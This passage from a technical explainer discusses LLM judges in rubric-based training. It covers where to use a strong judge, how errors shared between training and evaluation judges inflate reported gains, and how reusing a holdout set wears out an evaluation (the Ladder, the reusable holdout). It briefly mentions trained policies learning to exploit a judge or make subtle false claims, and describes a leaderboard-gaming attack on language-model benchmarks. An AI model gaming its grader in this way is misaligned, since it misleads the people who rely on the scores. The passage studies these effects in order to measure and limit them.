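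With three retrieved passages per question, Bansal and colleagues' two outside judges both gave each of the three policies trained with the rubric a higher average grade than the one trained without it, by 0.010 to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the judges ranked the three rubric-trained policies differently, and each judge's average grades for those three were within 0.002 of each other. The judges could therefore confirm that the rubric helped, but not which version of it worked best.

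### Where to use the only strong judge

A team with one strong judge has to decide whether to train with it or keep it for evaluation. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical results favor training with it, since training with their strong judge produced a larger real improvement than training with their weak one. But a policy trained against the strong judge may have learned to exploit it, and the weaker judges left for evaluation probably share some of its errors.

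The simple selection model favors training with the strong judge. Let the training judge's error be a and the evaluation judge's error be b. By the earlier formulas, the real share of the gain that the evaluation judge reports is

var(Q)/(var(Q) + Cov(a, b))

Swapping the two judges doesn't change this share. For example, let quality have a variance of 1, the strong judge's error a variance of 0.5 and the weak judge's error a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors. Choosing the best of 100 answers then gives:

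| Judge that selects | Gain in quality | Gain according to the other judge | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.05 | 2.77 | 74% |
| Weak | 1.77 | 2.40 | 74% |

Selecting with the strong judge gives better answers than selecting with the weak one, and the reported gain is no more inflated. In the model, the weak judge gives full credit for real improvements and makes the same kinds of errors after training as before. But a real weak judge may miss the subtle false claims that a policy learns to make, in which case the strong judge would be more useful for evaluation.

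Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a small judge may also be adequate for training. When the judges explained each verdict before giving it, the usual order, policies trained with the 20-billion-parameter judge scored higher than those trained with the 3-billion-parameter judge in seven of eight comparisons. When the judges gave the verdict first, the larger judge's policies scored higher in only three, lower in four and the same in one. Any family bias in the evaluation would have favored the larger judge's policies. Many of these differences are within the variation between repeated runs. The policies also had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger ones might be better at exploiting a small judge.

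A judge's accuracy also doesn't fully predict how well it trains a policy. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each rubric item from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, it agreed less often with the reference labels in all four settings tested. Yet policies trained on these ratings scored higher than those trained on the true-or-false judgments in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the training algorithm learns from differences in score between answers to the same question, and ratings produce fewer ties.

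The choice should therefore depend mainly on whether the team can get human grades. If experts can grade a few hundred of the final policy's answers, the team should train with the strong judge and use the expert grades to measure the gain. If not, it should keep the strong judge for evaluation and try to improve the cheap one, for example by changing the order of its output.

### How repeated use wears out an evaluation

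A reserved judge stays independent only while nobody uses its scores to make decisions. Suppose the finance team has its reserved judge grade 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the highest score. This is best-of-20 selection, with checkpoints in place of answers. The top checkpoint may have scored highest because the questions happened to suit it, or because it has more of the features that the judge overrates. Choosing a prompt or a training setting by the same score has the same effect.

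Luck alone can make the best-scoring checkpoint look better than it is. If all 20 checkpoints truly pass 60 percent of the time and each is graded on a different set of 400 questions, the best will appear to pass about 65 percent. The excess is smaller if they all answer the same questions, because their luck is then partly shared.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem using random data. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each data point and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could be more than 50 percent accurate on new data. They then chose 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and a separate holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be more than 63 percent accurate on the holdout set because they had already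 used that set to choose the attributes.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed revealing less each time someone consults the test. Their method, meant for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 2 points and published scores rounded to the nearest multiple of 2, five submissions might go as follows:

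| Submission | Actual test score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 60 |
| 2 | 61.4 | 60 |
| 3 | 62.9 | 62 |
| 4 | 63.6 | 62 |
| 5 | 64.7 | 64 |

The developer never learns that the second submission scored slightly higher than the first, so they can't build on a difference that may be luck. For k submissions and n test items, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, it can reach the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k. When they applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest, the ranking barely changed, because the contestants had overfitted little. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who respond only to clear improvements already do much the same thing as the Ladder.

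For each query, Dwork and colleagues' *reusable holdout* compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set. If they are close, the user sees only the training average. If they aren't, the user sees the holdout average with random noise added, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the user can no longer query the holdout set. In the experiment with random labels, this method prevented the false result.

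Neither method protects against a judge's errors. If a checkpoint scores higher only because its answers are longer, the Ladder will publish the improvement, and the training and holdout averages will agree under the reusable holdout.

The guarantees also require more data than most judge-based evaluations have. With 100 submissions and 10,000 graded answers, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees, with 95 percent confidence, only that the best published score is within about 15 points of the true value. With 500 answers, the margin is about 42 points. These are worst cases, and the Ladder was far more accurate in Blum and Hardt's experiments. The guarantee weakens if several people on a team consult the test separately. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

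Rubrics create another difficulty because developers often see a score for each item. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that the Ladder's protection weakens when users can weight several criteria as they like, since many more submissions can then be the best by some weighting. The test data needed grows with log k for a few fixed criteria, but with √k once the number of criteria is on the order of log k.

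Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks using thousands of submissions, each of which sent every question to one of two models at random. They then combined the submissions by majority vote, guided by the leaderboard's feedback. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49 percent of trials. When it revealed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had dominated, this happened in 95 percent of trials. They leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem, and they cite a study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. A team can reduce the risk by showing developers only the total rubric score.

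*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses prompts and settings chosen by their test scores. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who compared training judges.) The paper distinguishes the winning prompt's score on the questions used to find it from the score to expect on new questions if the whole search were repeated. Its method freezes a shortlist of candidates after the search, then repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. Developers can then report the expected score for each amount of searching. Like the Ladder, this method corrects for luck with the questions but not for a biased judge. A team worried about both should set aside some questions and an audit measure, and use them only after fixing the policy, the prompt and all the settings.

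### What a report should state

To judge how much of a reported gain is real, readers need to know:

1. Which models or metrics scored, filtered or selected outputs, which ones wrote training text, and which produced the reported result. The report should give their versions and prompts, and say which come from the same family or learned from one another.
2. Which rubrics, questions and preference data the training and the evaluation had in common.
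3. How often anyone consulted the evaluation, including for every checkpoint, prompt and setting it helped to choose, and whether developers saw scores for single answers or rubric items.
4. How many of the final policy's outputs people graded, who those people were, whether they knew which policy wrote each answer, and how their grades differed from the judge's.
5. The gain on each measure, with its uncertainty, including measures that didn't improve. In the pass-or-fail example, the finance team would report both the judge's 22 points and the corrected 10.
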